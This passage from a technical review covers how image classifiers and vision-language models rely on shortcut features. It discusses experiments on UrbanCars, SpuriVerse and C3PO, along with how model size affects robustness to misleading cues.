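| Last Layer Ensemble | None, but both shortcuts known | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| LADDER | Inferred from text | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Whenever group DRO or DFR had labels for only one shortcut, the accuracy drop caused by the other grew. The largest increase came from discarding images until the groups defined by the object were equal in size. Accuracy on cars where only the background was unusual fell from 82% to 33%. Accuracy on the hardest cases, where both features were unusual, rose from 29% to 31%, so a developer who checked only those would have seen a small improvement.

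Alavi explains this pattern with a linear model in which each feature adds to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts when it doesn't. A feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training contributes $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. If the car's shape indicates the right label in 90% of the training images and each shortcut does so in 95%, the shape contributes 2.20 and each shortcut contributes 2.94. The model is right if the total score is positive. When the shape is clear, the total scores are as follows.

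| Test image | Before correction | After correcting for the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts usual | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Unusual background | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Unusual object | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Both unusual | −3.69 | −0.75 |

The correction sets the background's contribution to zero and leaves the object's contribution at 2.94. A car with an unusual object is now misclassified because the usual background no longer offsets the object's effect. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the second shortcut than before.

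A description doesn't always have to cover every shortcut. If the shape were right 98% of the time, it would contribute 3.89, enough to outweigh either shortcut alone, so correcting for just one shortcut would fix every group.

Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was unusual from 97.3% to 93.5%. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, correcting four of them did not teach the network to ignore the rest, and it lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the uncorrected four were misleading.

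In Alavi's model, correcting the strongest shortcuts first requires the fewest corrections. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on ImageNet-9, a smaller version of ImageNet, relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks. The shortcut that looks strongest can also change during training. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Someone describing the errors after the first pass could easily miss the network's reliance on the object.

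The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues list style transfer, which changes an image's texture, as a method that strengthens another shortcut. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points after training with style transfer, compared with 30 points without it. The class has only 50 validation images, so this difference is three images.

Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, trains a separate output layer for each kind of edit, such as a changed background. Another layer estimates which kind of change a test image contains and weights the outputs accordingly. LADDER also trains several output layers, but it does not need a list of shortcuts in advance. Ghosh and colleagues report smaller drops in accuracy for LADDER than for Last Layer Ensemble, but LADDER's average accuracy is lower, at 92.2% compared with 96.7%. If LADDER's drops are measured from that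 average, its accuracy when both shortcuts are unusual is 88.4%, slightly below the 90.8% for Last Layer Ensemble.

Both results suggest that correcting several shortcuts together can avoid the problem. Alavi also had language models describe suspected shortcuts from a classifier's mistakes, and the models named both shortcuts in UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% with ready-made edits for each shortcut, but only to 72.0% with edits from an image generator. Across the data sets Alavi tested, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the checks changed the type of background.

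### Shortcuts absent from the training examples

Training on many different shortcuts might teach a model to resist misleading cues in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* on vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from real errors. In one kind of error, a model shown a person holding an umbrella answers that the weather is rainy, although the sun is visible.

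GPT-4o incorrectly answered 11,225 of 55,911 questions from four existing benchmarks. It then reviewed these errors and attributed 1,717 to shortcuts. The review prompt stated that a shortcut was the likely cause, and human reviewers accepted only 194 of the 1,717 attributions.

For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the shortcut and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 points less accurate with the shortcut present. This left 124 types of shortcut, each with one real question and ten synthetic ones. With ten images per condition, 30 points is a difference of three answers, so a few cases may have passed by chance.

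The 15 models they tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered between 15% and 38% of the real questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. These low scores are less surprising given that the researchers had selected questions on which a tempting answer had already misled GPT-4o. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

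Yang and colleagues first gave the model a general warning that some features might be misleading, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without using them. The table shows accuracy on the real questions.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 35.5% | 37.9% |
| Reason step by step | 25.0% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| Warning about misleading features | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |

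The warning helped all three models and changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 2 points. It is an easy first step, although even the best result was only 11 points above guessing.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers divided the data by type of shortcut, so no type in the test set appeared in training. The table gives averages over five such splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, new shortcut types | Qwen, new shortcut types | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
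|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Real shortcut questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic shortcut questions | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Practice with the question format can't explain these gains, since fine-tuning on ordinary questions helped Llama only slightly and Qwen not at all. The models learned something that applied to shortcuts they hadn't seen in training. Each test set had only about 25 real questions, but the gains of 38 and 43 points are far larger than the variation between splits.

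The models may have improved by learning to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every shortcut question. Their lower accuracy on ordinary questions fits this explanation. Showing the fine-tuned models images of people with umbrellas in real rain could test this. If a model now answers "sunny", it has learned to reject the umbrella cue instead of using the sky to judge the weather.

The new types were also somewhat familiar. All 124 types fall into six broad categories, and about 70% involve either a visually dominant object or objects that often appear together. Because the researchers split the data by type rather than category, the result supports transfer to new types of shortcut within familiar categories.

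The trade-off is worthwhile only if misleading cues are common enough. Llama gained 38.4 points on shortcut questions and lost 16.6 on ordinary ones, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than 30% of questions resemble those in SpuriVerse. For Qwen, the threshold is 24%. The reviewers confirmed only 194 such cases among 55,911 questions in the original benchmarks. When fine-tuned on the real shortcut questions, Qwen gained only 10.4 points but lost no accuracy on ordinary questions.

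These results differ from Alavi's test with eight shortcuts, where nothing transferred. One likely reason is that Alavi's four uncorrected shortcuts still predicted the label during training, so using them still improved the network's predictions. SpuriVerse also covers far more kinds of cue.

### Corrections that spread too far

The loss on ordinary questions is one example of a correction affecting inputs it shouldn't. Stephan and colleagues designed C3PO, their method for training on written feedback, to prevent this. The training data includes requests that the feedback covers, similar requests that it doesn't, and unrelated requests. The model revises its own first answers to the requests that the feedback covers.

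The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{pref}}(D_{\text{covered}}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{copy}}(D_{\text{unrelated}}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{copy}}(D_{\text{similar}}).$$

The first term trains the model to prefer each revised answer to the original one. The other two train it to reproduce its original answers to unrelated requests and to similar requests that the feedback doesn't cover. The table compares ways of training on the generated data, using the same scores as the earlier comparison with prompting. Scores should be high in the first column and low in the second.

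| Training | Feedback applies | Feedback doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitate revised answers and keep other answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference term only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, all three terms | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Dropping the last two terms made C3PO worse on both measures, so examples of where a correction does not apply matter as much as examples of where it does. The second column averages the absolute size of every change, so an unmodified model could also score above zero if its answers vary between samples.

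Fixes can interfere with each other, as they did in the experiments with CoDev, but C3PO avoided this in a small test. Stephan and colleagues trained separate weight updates for two pieces of feedback and added them together. Across ten pairs, the model with both updates followed the feedback about as well as models with only one, with no more unwanted change. They did not test larger collections.

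The consistency training that Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested had a similar problem, since it reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Image classifiers can also lose useful evidence. In one of Alavi's tests, the animal alone was enough to classify only about 73% of the cat and dog pictures. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on average in groups where the model already ignored every misleading shortcut, because the remaining shortcuts had been supplying the right answer when the animal was unclear.

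### Larger models

In the July 2026 study of 194 CLIP-type models by Sarridis and colleagues, model size predicted ordinary ImageNet accuracy well (rank correlation 0.68) but hardly predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Using larger models may therefore not remove the need for targeted corrections. The table shows how model size and the amount of training data correlate with accuracy on different UrbanCars images.

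| UrbanCars images | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts usual | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Unusual background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Unusual object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both unusual | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models tended to do better mainly when at least one shortcut supported the right answer. More training data was associated with better accuracy on all four kinds of image. Filtering the data may also matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, although the two sets of models may also differ in architecture.

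The weak relationship with size depends partly on the wording of the class descriptions. With a standard set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19 instead of 0.05, which is still weak but unlikely to be due to chance with 194 models.

Other studies give mixed results on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a watermark lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by 26.7 points, but lowered a large CLIP model's accuracy by only 4.4. On SpuriVerse, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did better than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions but worse on the real shortcut questions (31.5% against 37.9%). Size alone did not make correction unnecessary in these tests. However, the models in the July study had at most 3.6 billion parameters and no task-specific training,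 and SpuriVerse tested models from 2025 or earlier, so neither result shows whether the strongest models of late 2026 still need correction.
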